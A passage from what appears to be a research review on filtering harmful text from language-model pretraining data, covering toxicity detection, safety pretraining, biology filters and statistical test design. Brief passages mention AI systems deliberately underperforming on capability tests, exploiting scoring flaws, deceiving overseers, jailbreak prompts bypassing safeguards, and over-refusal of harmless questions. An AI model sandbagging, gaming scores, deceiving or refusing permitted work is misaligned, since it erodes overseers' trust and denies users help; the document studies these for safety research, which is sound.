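| Above 0.95 removed | 98% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% | 0 |
| Above 0.9 removed | 95% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% | −9% |
| Above 0.7 removed | 86% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% | −24% |
| Above 0.5 removed | 76% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% | −35% |
| Above 0.3 removed | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% | −52% |
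| C4 word list | 79% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8% | −26% |
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% | +16% |

Each row comes from one training run, so a half-point difference means little. But the average fell further with every stricter threshold, and it did so again when the researchers filtered the Pile (by 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.7%), which is unlikely to have happened twice by chance.

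The smaller amount of training data does not explain the fall either. Removing the Pile's most toxic 19% lowered the average detection score by 1.6%, while removing all its code and mathematics, also 19%, raised it by 0.2%. The model that detected toxicity best on all four tasks was trained on C4 with the least toxic text removed, so its data had a higher proportion of toxic text than any other model's. Longpre and colleagues recommend this reversed filter to anyone building a model for moderation.

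Most of the losses are small. At a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by about a third and detection by less than 2%, a trade many developers would accept. At the strictest threshold, the ToxiGen score fell by less than one point, but the score on the hardest material, DynaHate's fourth round, fell by 8.6 points. Part of that drop may be due to an unlucky run, because the Pile model with the same threshold lost only 2.8 points on the same task. If the pattern is real, a developer who checked detection with ToxiGen alone would see almost no loss. Toxicity labels also tend to be biased against dialect, so a higher score on these tasks does not always mean fairer moderation.

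Every model was fine-tuned on examples of the task it was tested on, and the filtered ones still did not catch up, which makes the result more serious. Many people now skip fine-tuning and describe their rules to a model in a prompt instead. Longpre and colleagues did not test that, though they suspect the results would be similar. The gap could also be wider with prompting, because nothing after pretraining would make up for the missing examples.

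Other filters can hide the loss. Removing low-quality text raised detection scores by about 2%, possibly because toxic documents in these corpora tended to have higher quality scores. A developer who applied a quality filter and a toxicity filter together might therefore see no change in detection, although the model would have detected toxic text better without the toxicity filter.

The reduction shown in the last column of the table is also a loss for red-teamers. A model that drafts test cases has to write what an abusive user would plausibly write, and the strictest filter halved the models' tendency to produce such text. Developers count this reduction as a success, which it is for a public chatbot.

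### Adding toxic text on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* reports a similar result from adding harmful text instead of removing it. The researchers kept the amount of C4 text constant and added 4chan posts until these made up 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the data, training each model twice with different random seeds. Detection on ToxiGen improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose, and a moderate share also improved MMLU scores. The models with more 4chan text therefore also trained on more text overall, about 28% more at the top of the range, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. Training a model on the same amount of additional clean text would have settled this.

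The researchers also ran 8,960 labelled ToxiGen statements through each model, recorded the activity of its 384 attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text), and trained a simple classifier on each head to separate toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, these classifiers were more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained only on C4, by 0.67 to 1.18 points (95% confidence interval). The gain is small, but the model trained on 4chan data also had more heads whose classifiers were very accurate.

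Their explanation, much like the earlier one for rare facts, is that a model lacks room to store everything separately. It represents each concept as a direction in its internal space, and some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept,

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. In a toy model trained on artificial sequences, a rare pattern had high entanglement, which dropped sharply as the researchers made the pattern more common. If toxicity works the same way, a filtered model will store it in a direction that it shares with unrelated ideas. For a moderator, the likely symptom would be false alarms, because anything that activates the unrelated idea would look a little toxic too.

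The shared direction also matters for controlling what a model writes. Without intervention, the model with 10% of its data from 4chan wrote more toxic text on ToxiGen prompts than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers then shifted the models' internal activity away from toxicity during text generation. The weakest setting lowered the score to 16.3 for the 4chan model and 36.3 for the clean one, with nearly equal losses on ordinary web text (2.65 and 2.63). The strongest setting lowered the 4chan model's score to 2.6 but raised its loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, an 84% increase in perplexity.

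Conventional post-training gave less consistent results. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model and the clean one scored nearly the same, at 37.6 and 39.3. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, they scored 27.5 and 38.9. The researchers also tried 200 prompts designed to bypass the models' safeguards. With strong steering, these prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, a gap of about one and a half standard errors.

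### What Maini and colleagues tested

Maini and colleagues looked for a middle course between removing harmful text and leaving it unchanged. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several versions of the same web data. The simplest version kept only text with a harm score of 0. They then added, one at a time, rewritten pages (made from text with scores of 1 to 3), refusal dialogues and moral lessons.

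The researchers measured safety by how often a model complied with harmful requests. After ordinary safety training, every model had a rate near zero. Differences appeared when they fine-tuned the models further on harmless arithmetic problems, which often weakens safety training by accident. The table gives the rates after this fine-tuning, along with the average score on nine standard benchmarks and the score on one of them, TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

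| Pretraining data | Complied with harmful requests | Benchmark average | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Harm score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% | not given | not given |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse at resisting harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. However, a 5-point difference between two models could have other causes. Compliance is also an indirect measure of recognition, since a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply.

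The benchmark averages are almost identical, but the individual scores moved in different directions. The last model in the table scored 4.7% on GSM8K, compared with 7.0% for the unfiltered model. It also scored 1.9 points lower on TriviaQA, but 3.1 points higher on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns. Every model scored around 27 to 29% on MMLU, barely above chance. None of the nine benchmarks involves judging whether a text is harmful.

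The over-refusal test comes closest to measuring whether a model can recognise harmful text. Maini and colleagues took 300 requests from PHTest, a set of harmless questions on controversial or harmful-seeming subjects, and had another model classify each answer as helpful, unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. To answer well, a model has to see that a question about poison can be innocent. Maini and colleagues report that safety pretraining did not increase refusals, although in their introduction they mention a modest increase in over-refusal. Three hundred questions are too few to detect a small increase: if two models each refused about 10%, the standard error of the difference would be 2.4 percentage points.

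Refusal rates show recognition only when a developer reads them in pairs. Let h be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and f the share of harmless ones. A standard measure of how well it tells them apart is

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.1. Another that refuses 95% and 36% has a d′ of 2.0. The second model would look much safer on a test made up only of harmful requests, but it is no better at recognising them. It is only more cautious. The added refusal dialogues could in principle have had this effect. If the PHTest result holds up, they did not, and the models did become better at separating the two kinds of request.

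The warning markers are the most promising part of the project for moderation. Maini and colleagues inserted the marker at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages and never in safe ones. Together with the other interventions, this brought compliance down to about 8%. When the marker was introduced only in fine-tuning, the figure was about 30%. A model trained this way could also serve as a detector, because the probability it assigns to the marker is a rough estimate of how harmful the text so far is. That estimate might be too low for long passages without a marker, since long harmful passages in training would almost always contain one. The main experiments cover what the models write and refuse, not how accurately the marker identifies harmful text written by others.

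### Why filtered knowledge may behave differently

Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medicine did not make their models hard to control on that subject, contrary to what the results above suggest. They fine-tuned their largest chat-trained models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary instructions. They then tested the models on new examples of both, repeating the procedure with three random seeds.

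The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more ordinary instructions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, so the advantage comes from token removal rather than token filtering in general. The document-filtered model did worst because it refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

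Rathi and Radford suggest that learning to refuse medical questions is easier than recognising toxicity. A model that has never been trained to predict medical words can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic text doesn't look unfamiliar, because most of its words also appear in harmless text, so the model has to judge how a writer uses them. A further test supports this explanation. Simple classifiers trained on the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical words from other words nearly as well as those trained on the unfiltered model's, and the gap closed as the models grew. But the classifiers for the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

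O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their own filtering produced a lasting safeguard, while the models of Maini and colleagues, and those trained without 4chan, were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour after filtering. When they tested the models of Maini and colleagues themselves, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that this is because toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are propensities. A model does not need precise knowledge to be rude, so removing examples would not remove the possibility, and might leave the model less able to recognise what it should avoid. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents would remove the facts.

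The evidence fits the proposal fairly well, but Longpre and colleagues found that filtering does make a base model less toxic. Exposure to toxic text helps with detection and makes later training or steering work better, so a developer who releases a model without further training might still be right to filter.

### A disguised request about a pathogen

The proposal is harder to apply when recognising harm requires precise knowledge. Suppose someone describes a dangerous procedure with a pathogen as routine laboratory work and asks a model for help. The request contains no abuse or threat, but a virologist would be alarmed because she knows what the steps lead to. A biology filter removes that knowledge. Yet under O'Brien and colleagues' distinction, a developer should expect filtering to impair a model's ability to recognise an insult but not its ability to recognise this request as harmful.

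A filtered model may not recognise a dangerous request, but this matters little if the user needs it to supply the dangerous facts, because it does not know them. It matters more if the user supplies the technical material and wants help using it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biology supplied in the prompt, so such a model might help without being able to tell that it should refuse. The refusal training that worked for Rathi and Radford would offer limited protection, because their health questions were openly medical, and a disguised request would contain fewer of the unfamiliar words that seem to have triggered refusals.

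A filtered model would have a different problem when moderating other people's requests. If it can recognise biology but cannot tell one part of the field from another, it must either flag nearly everything about biology, including questions from students and hospital staff, or let dangerous requests through with the harmless ones. This is an inference from simple classifiers on fairly small models and may not hold for much larger ones. How often a filtered model misses a disguised request that its unfiltered counterpart would catch is still unknown.

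Developers who run models on their own servers can compensate for this loss by giving the public a filtered model and screening its inputs and outputs with an unfiltered one. The unfiltered model never answers users, so it cannot pass on to them what it learned from harmful text. People who download an open-weight model usually have no such screen. If a small platform has access only to filtered base models, any moderation tool it builds from them will start out worse at recognising harmful text, and Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning would not fully fix this.

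### Helping with safety research without having read about AI misbehaviour

Tice and colleagues' filter on discussion of AI raises the same problem for researchers who study dangerous AI behaviour. They might use a model to flag signs of deception in records of another system's work, suggest situations in which a system might misbehave, or summarise earlier research. A model trained without accounts of AI misbehaviour would probably still recognise an ordinary lie, because the web contains many examples of people lying. It would have learned less about misconduct that mostly concerns machines, such as deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Few documents describe these in detail, so they are more like the rare facts discussed earlier than like toxicity.

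Researchers could put the relevant papers in the prompt, as with other missing facts, but that helps less when a model must notice something nobody has described or invent a test that would seem realistic to a capable system. A model trained without stories about machines deceiving their makers would presumably write tamer scenarios.

One reason to accept some of this loss is that researchers who use a model to monitor other models need to be able to trust it. The model that knows most about deception by AI systems might also be somewhat more inclined to deceive. A developer could keep an unfiltered model for research and restrict its access to anything important, but would then have to maintain two models.

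Tice and colleagues did not measure how useful their filtered model would be for such work, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. To compare the filtered and unfiltered models directly, researchers could give both the same records, some with planted deception, and count how many deceptive records each model catches and how many honest ones it wrongly flags.

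## Building test sets from what a filter removed

A filter produces an exact record of the text a model did not train on, and the harmless part of that text is a natural place to look for hidden losses. Developers have mostly used this record for spot checks. O'Brien and colleagues printed a dozen removed documents and Chen and colleagues read a sample of theirs, but neither team reported testing its models on such text. Such a test needs a pool of harmless documents that the filter would remove, a comparison pool, and enough questions to detect a loss of a few points.

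### Collecting documents that neither model has read

Testing on the documents that a filter removed would give a misleading result, because the unfiltered model was trained on them and the filtered model was not. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models memorise rare, specific information, and that their predictions on a text can change drastically depending on whether one particular example was in the training data. The test would therefore partly measure whether the unfiltered model had memorised the documents. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports that this memorisation is stronger and lasts longer in larger models, so the error would probably grow with model size. A developer needs to know whether the filtered model is worse at new text of the same kind, such as next week's forum posts in the same slang.

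The developer should therefore set aside a random sample of the corpus before training, keep it out of both models' training data, and run the filter over it. The sample can be small. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents, so 12,000 held-out documents would yield about 1,000 flagged ones. Their two-stage filter, with its threshold at 0.5, flagged only 0.94%, so the same yield would take about 106,000 documents, which is still less than 0.03% of their pretraining set. The developer should also search the training corpus for copies of the held-out pages, because websites often republish each other's text and a copy in the training data would bring back the memorisation problem.

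Researchers outside the company can use a web crawl made after the models' training data ends. Stranisci and Hardmeier did the first step of this by running seven public filters over five samples of an August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They found no evidence that the mix of people mentioned differed between samples, which suggests that a sample of this size is stable enough for fairly common kinds of text. One disadvantage of a later crawl is that some pages describe events that neither model could know about.

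### Marking the harmless documents

The next step is to sample a fixed number of flagged documents from each source and have people mark each one as target text, harmless or unclear. A plain random sample would contain few forum posts or encyclopedia entries, because most of what O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed from the midtraining data came from one collection of scientific papers. Researchers can weight the results afterwards if they want an overall figure.

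The readers need a written definition of the filter's target and familiarity with the kind of text they are judging. A virologist should judge borderline biology, and native speakers should judge dialect. Two people should read each document independently. If they often disagree, the filter's target is probably too vague to define a mistake. Unclear documents should go in a separate pool, because leaving them in the test set would mix intended losses with unintended ones.

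A language model can do the first round of labelling, as Llama 3.3 70B did for O'Brien and colleagues. But a classifier trained on those labels is likely to repeat the model's mistakes. If Llama labelled every mention of Covid as dangerous biology, the classifier would learn to do the same, and a pool that relied on Llama's labels would leave out exactly those false positives. People should therefore read samples of both the documents that the model labels as target text and those it labels as harmless.

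For a token filter, the researchers apply the same procedure to passages. They look for harmless sentences in which the filter masked or removed words, and keep the whole passage so readers can see the context.

### Drawing a control pool

A filtered model may do badly on the flagged harmless documents for reasons unrelated to the filter's mistakes, such as poor replacement data or a training run that went slightly worse overall. The control pool consists of unflagged documents from the same held-out sample, and shows how much worse the model is on comparable text that the filter leaves alone.

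Each flagged document needs an unflagged counterpart with the same source, length and topic frequency. Source matters because models find some kinds of writing harder to predict than others, so comparing flagged forum posts with unflagged encyclopedia entries would mix differences in style with differences in subject. Length matters because filters like the biology blocklist flag long pages more often, and a model predicts the end of a long page better than its beginning. Researchers can estimate topic frequency with document counts like those of Kandpal and colleagues.

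For example, the biology filter mistakenly removed the page on the cancelled 2020 basketball tournament. A good control would be the page on the same tournament in another year, which is similar in length, layout and obscurity. A page on the national championship would be a poor control because far more documents cover that event.

Matching on the subject itself is riskier, because a filter may remove so much immunology, for example, that the model becomes worse at the whole field. If the control pool consists of unflagged immunology pages, the model will do badly on both pools and the filter will seem harmless. A control pool from a distant subject would show the damage. Researchers who suspect a loss in neighbouring subjects should draw two control pools, one from the same field and one from elsewhere. A large gap between the flagged pool and the same-field pool suggests that the loss is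 limited to text like the flagged pages, while a large gap between the two control pools suggests that the model has become worse at the whole field.

### Turning the pools into tests

The simplest test is to measure each model's loss on the removed documents. This requires no new test questions, and it works on small models. Rathi and Radford found that only their largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters, were strong enough for question-based tests to show whether filtering had any effect. Loss also gives a score for every token, so it can detect small changes. But it can exaggerate the damage from some filters. Rathi and Radford describe raw loss as "privileged" by loss masking, because masking stops the model from practising the predictions that the test measures. A model might understand a masked word when it reads one and still give it a low probability.

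Short questions test knowledge more directly than loss does. They should come without answer options, as in the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, to rule out shortcuts. Questions written from held-out documents have a problem that loss does not, which is that neither model could have learned a fact that appears only in a held-out page. Each question must therefore concern something that other documents in the unfiltered corpus also mention, which a search can confirm.

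Free-form tasks are the closest to what users do. Each model explains something, gives advice or continues a story, and a judge scores the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Rathi and Radford asked models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the answers were relevant, coherent and correct. Their control was Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with the medical items removed. They chose it because its wording resembles that of the health questions. Token filtering made the health answers several times less coherent and at least ten times less often correct, with no major drop on Alpaca. They measured damage to the filtered subject itself, but the same design would work with questions based on harmless pages that the filter flagged.

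The table matches the tests to the five suspected losses.

| Suspected loss | Most suitable test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Short questions | In which city did organisers cancel the 2020 tournament? |
| Harmless subjects near a filtered one | Short questions, then free-form tasks | Explain why atropine helps after insecticide poisoning |
| Dialect and informal language | Loss on raw text, then short questions about meaning | Does "he be driving" describe a habit or a single trip? |
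| Fiction and other creative writing | Free-form tasks judged by readers | Continue a scene in which a kidnapper makes a phone call |
| Recognising harmful text | Short questions that ask for a label | Is this message a threat or a joke between friends? |

The test for recognising harmful text also needs some documents that the readers marked as target text, because false alarms, like refusal rates, mean little on their own. The readers' marking already provides both kinds of document for a toxicity filter, but the target text for a weapons filter is dangerous to keep or circulate.

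### The difference of differences

Let F be the filtered model's score on a pool and U the matched unfiltered model's. The measure is

D = (F_flagged − U_flagged) − (F_control − U_control)

This design, called difference-in-differences, comes from econometrics. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* used it to estimate how well language models had memorised particular texts. The table shows invented scores on short questions.

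| Pool | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless flagged documents | 50% | 43% | −7 |
| Control documents | 54% | 52% | −2 |

Here D is −7 − (−2) = −5 points. The filtered model is slightly weaker in general and loses another 5 points on text like the false positives. If it had scored 47% on the control pool, it would have fallen by 7 points on both pools, D would be zero, and the filter's mistakes would not have caused the drop.

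Researchers should publish both gaps as well as D. If good replacement data had raised the control score to 56% and the filtered model had scored 47% on the flagged pool, D would again be −5, but a user asking about the flagged subjects would see a drop of only 3 points.

The measure assumes that, without the filter's mistakes, the gap between the models would have been the same on both pools. That is more plausible when the unfiltered model scores about the same on each. If it scored 50% on the flagged pool and 95% on the control pool, a general weakness in the filtered model might lower its flagged score by several points and hardly change its control score. Researchers can avoid this by choosing control documents of similar difficulty, but using the unfiltered model's answers to pick the questions would bias the comparison. If two equally good models each answer half the questions correctly,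 and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions, keeping only those the unfiltered model got right would give it 100% and the other model 80%, a 20-point loss that does not exist. A third model can rate the difficulty instead.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several checks that would suit this test, although it measures changes in models' behaviour, not lost knowledge. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference when nothing has changed. Another is a positive control, a known effect that the method should detect. The text a filter targets could serve as the positive control, since the filtered model should be clearly worse there. The method also sets in advance how small a difference counts as no difference, a step missing from the compression claims that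 Singh examined.

### How many questions

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that many experiments on language systems fell short of this. Suppose that the unfiltered model scores p₁ and the filtered one p₂, and that each answers its own separate set of n questions. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level,

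n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall from 50% to 45%, this gives about 1,560 questions per model.

The number is much smaller if both models answer the same questions, because only the questions on which they disagree carry information about the difference. Card and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for this case. If b questions are right only for the unfiltered model and c only for the filtered one, the test statistic is

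χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant. If the models disagree on a share d of the questions and the true fall is δ, the number needed is

n = ( 1.96 · √d + 0.84 · √(d − δ²) )² / δ²

With d at 20% and δ at 5 points, this comes to about 625 questions. On a typical test of that size, the models would disagree on 125, with only the unfiltered model right on about 78 and only the filtered model right on about 47. That gives a χ² of 7.7, well above the threshold.

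Estimating D requires more questions than this because the control gap also has sampling error. The last column of the next table assumes that the models also disagree on 20% of the control questions and that their control scores are equal.

| Fall from 50% | Separate questions, per model | Same questions for both models | Difference of differences, per pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 | 155 | 310 |
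| 5 points | 1,560 | 625 | 1,250 |
| 3 points | 4,350 | 1,740 | 3,490 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,920 | 7,850 |

With 1,250 questions in each pool, the invented result of −5 points would have a standard error of about 1.8 points and a 95% interval from −8.5 to −1.5. A larger control pool can partly make up for a small flagged one. With four times as many control questions as flagged ones, about 780 flagged questions would be enough to detect a 5-point loss. This makes sense when harmless flagged documents are scarce, because control documents can be found without much reading.

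The disagreement rate is a guess. If the models disagreed on 30% of questions, the test would need 940 questions instead of 625. A pilot test of one or two hundred questions would give a rough estimate of the rate. Card and colleagues found that, for models submitted to one reading test, agreement on the practice questions predicted agreement on the final ones almost perfectly.

Several questions about one document give less information than the same number spread over many documents, because a model that misunderstands the document will tend to miss them all. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The remedy is to treat each document as the unit of analysis, for example by resampling whole documents when estimating the standard error. If each document supplied five questions, and the differences between the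 models' scores on those questions had a correlation of 0.3, the researchers would need about 1,375 questions from 275 documents instead of 625 questions from 625 documents.

In free-form tasks, the same model can also answer a question well once and badly the next time. Asking each question more than once reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of its score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further requires more questions. Human evaluations also need enough judges. In an illustration by Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer one of two systems. A test with 100 people would usually detect this preference, but one with 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time.

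Small tests also exaggerate the losses they detect. With 100 shared questions and 20% disagreement, a drop has to reach almost 9 points to be significant. If the true loss were 3 points, the test would usually miss it, and any significant loss it did find would be about three times too large. A significant result from a small pool is therefore a good reason to collect a larger pool, but it is a poor estimate of the size of the loss.

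### Cost, misuse and withheld data

Reading the flagged documents is the main expense, and it depends on the filter's precision. By Llama's labels, about 89% of the web pages that the biology blocklist flagged were harmless. Two people who each spent two minutes on every page could read 1,000 pages in about 67 hours of combined work and find roughly 890 harmless ones. With a more precise filter, if only one flagged page in ten were harmless, finding that many would take about 600 hours. That is still a modest cost compared with the training runs. A developer with a precise filter could also reasonably accept a smaller pool, since the filter removes less harmless text.

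The procedure only covers text like the filter's false positives. It would miss a loss caused by correctly removing target text, unless the researchers add a pool of text from a neighbouring subject. It also does not apply directly to developers who add documents, as Tice and colleagues did, because there is no removed text to sample.

The harmless pool should be safe to publish, but the marking also produces a set of documents that experts have confirmed as target text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data may be the main obstacle for anyone trying to train dangerous knowledge back into an open model. They report that even the fairly harmless biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material behind the WMDP tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. A developer should therefore keep the confirmed target text private or delete it, and publish only how much there was. Even the harmless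 pool could help someone work out where the filter's boundary lies, though this seems a smaller danger. Public test questions also tend to end up in later training data, so the developer should hold some back.

O'Brien and colleagues did not release the data that their filter removed, "in an abundance of caution". That is defensible for a biology filter, but it prevents outsiders from checking the harmless part of the removed data. They did release their filtering code and their models, including the unfiltered one. An outside team could run the filter over fresh web pages, mark the false positives and test the models on them without seeing the withheld data. Most commercial developers keep their filtering scripts private, so only they can run this test on their models.

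## Comparing a filtered model with one trained on unfiltered data

Even with a good test set, a researcher can attribute a difference between two models' scores to a filter only if the models differ in nothing else that matters. Developers can match some parts of training exactly, such as the model's size, but they have more trouble controlling for the text that replaces what the filter removed and for chance variation between runs.

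### What must be equal

Architecture and token count are the easiest variables to match. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model with the same architecture on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models made slightly more than one pass through their smaller datasets.

Midtraining and post-training also need to be the same for both models, because a small amount of text late in training can change scores a lot. Tice and colleagues put all their models through identical post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. For each benchmark, they also gave every model the same number of worked examples in the prompt. A developer who tuned such settings separately for the filtered model could raise its scores by a few points and hide part of a loss.

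The two models can't see their data in an identical order, because the filtered model skips some documents. Some training software increases the mismatch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained dozens of small models to measure chance variation, used a program that shuffles documents and then packs them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens. With such a program, deleting one document would shift the boundaries of the sequences after it. A developer could avoid most of this by filling each gap with replacement text of the same length, so that every remaining document reaches both models at the same step.

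### What fills the gap

Tice and colleagues repeated retained text, so the filtered model read the average surviving document about 1.1 times. The repetition is probably harmless. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the benefit of repeating text shrinks after about four passes. Midtraining is more of a concern. The blocklist flagged 7.88% of the midtraining data, and Tice and colleagues write that they filled the gaps by sampling from the retained pretraining corpus. If they did the same for midtraining, ordinary web pages replaced some of the richer text, which could lower benchmark scores for reasons unrelated to AI.

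O'Brien and colleagues instead replaced the documents filtered out of one model's midtraining data with scientific documents that the classifier had cleared. Suppose that the filter's mistakes cause a model to lose 4 points on questions about physiology, and that the extra science text recovers 3. The published comparison would show a loss of 1 point. That figure is right for a developer who copies the whole procedure, but a developer who used the same filter and replaced the removed documents with random web pages would lose much more.

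Two of the published models share the same pretraining filter but differ in midtraining, where one used only the blocklist and the other also used the classifier. The second scores 1.6 points higher on MMLU. This could be due to the smaller amount of text removed, the cleared documents that replaced it, or chance, and the published models are not enough to separate these explanations.

### A third model with text removed at random

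A third model would separate the effect of removing text from the effect of removing this particular text. Its training data would have the same number of tokens removed at random and the gap filled in the same way, with nothing else changed. In an invented example, the unfiltered model scores 50% on harmless immunology questions, the random-removal model 49% and the filtered model 44%.

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
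|---|---|---|
| Random removal against unfiltered | −1 | Less distinct text and more repetition |
| Filtered against random removal | −5 | The filter's choice of text |
| Filtered against unfiltered | −6 | Both together |

Neither of the 6.9-billion-parameter studies trained a control model on data with examples removed at random, but researchers have used this kind of control with fine-tuning data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a filter meant to remove examples that would make a model misbehave. The filter deleted 244 of 1,000 conversations, so the researchers also fine-tuned models after deleting 244 at random. For Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, the filter reduced misbehaviour more than random deletion did. For GPT-4.1, random deletion did better, and a second run of the selection method gave the same ordering. Without the control, the researchers might have credited the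 filter with an improvement that came from training on less data.

For pretraining, the control should match the filter in the number of tokens removed, not the number of documents. The C4 word list removed 7.6% of documents but 21% of tokens, so deleting 7.6% of documents at random would remove only about a third as much text. A researcher who suspects a loss in the neighbouring sciences could add a control that deletes scientific papers at random. If the filtered model did no worse than that control, the loss would come from having less science rather than from which papers the filter removed.

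For a mild filter, random removal should do very little. If loss falls as a power of the amount of text with an exponent of 0.05, as in the earlier illustration, training on 9.3% less text without any replacement would raise the loss from 3.00 to about 3.015 nats. A developer short of compute could reasonably skip the control in that case. The control matters more for filters that remove a fifth of the corpus or more. It can also reveal other problems. If deleting 9% of the text at random lowered a score by several points, something else would have gone wrong, or the runs would be very noisy.

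### How much two runs of the same recipe differ

Tice and colleagues could not afford repeat runs, as they estimated that each run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. An earlier paper, *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models for research, estimated that training with 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million and trained one copy of each model instead.

The closest measurement for models of this size is in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, for which Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, changing only the random starting parameters. If σ is the standard deviation of a score across such runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 · σ and exceeds 2.77σ by chance about one time in twenty. The table lists, in points, that threshold and the largest score drops in two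 groups of models from the published suites.

| Benchmark | σ across ten runs | Chance threshold | Largest fall, O'Brien's filtered models | Largest fall, Tice's models with good-AI documents added to unfiltered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.57 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 6 |
| PIQA | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 11 |
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.3 | not tested |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.1 | not tested | 5 |

By this standard, the large falls after adding documents are not due to chance. The MMLU fall after filtering only just passes the threshold, as does one filtered model's gain of 1.9 points on PIQA. Nobody would have predicted that gain, so the real threshold for these models may be higher. Madaan and colleagues kept the data order fixed, so the spread they measured leaves out one source of variation. Their models scored about 26% on MMLU and 4% on GSM8K, and the spread could be different for more capable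 models.

Results for smaller models are broadly similar. Van der Wal and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with spikes in training loss. A developer should therefore check the loss curves of the filtered and unfiltered models before trusting a comparison between them.

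Accuracy was steady, but runs with different seeds often disagreed on individual answers. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions where chance agreement is 25%, this means two runs choose different answers more than a third of the time. If the unfiltered model knows a fact that the filtered one doesn't, the filter may therefore not be the cause.

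Narrow tests can vary more between runs than averages do, which makes hidden losses harder to detect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds. Its average over several benchmarks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but its score on BLiMP, a grammar test, varied by 1.6 points. BLiMP has tens of thousands of sentence pairs, so randomly flipped answers can't explain that much variation, and some runs must have learned grammar less well. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) found something similar in copies of BERT, an older Google model. On one measure of gender bias, the copies' average scores varied about twice as much as they would have if the pretraining seed made no difference.

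Post-training also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with only the seed changed, and the spread in scores was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test. That was a small adaptation to one language, so it may be a poor guide to large post-training runs. But Tice and colleagues post-trained every model separately, so their results would have included some noise of this kind.

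Scores based on the probability a model gives to an answer are less noisy than right-or-wrong scores. Madaan and colleagues found that probability-based scores had a much higher ratio of average to standard deviation. That ratio overstates the benefit, because these scores also tend to move less when a model changes. For comparing pretraining recipes, the researchers recommend the cloze version of MMLU, which leaves the answer options out of the prompt. Its standard deviation was 0.22 points, compared with 0.57 for the usual version.

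### Fixing the acceptable loss in advance

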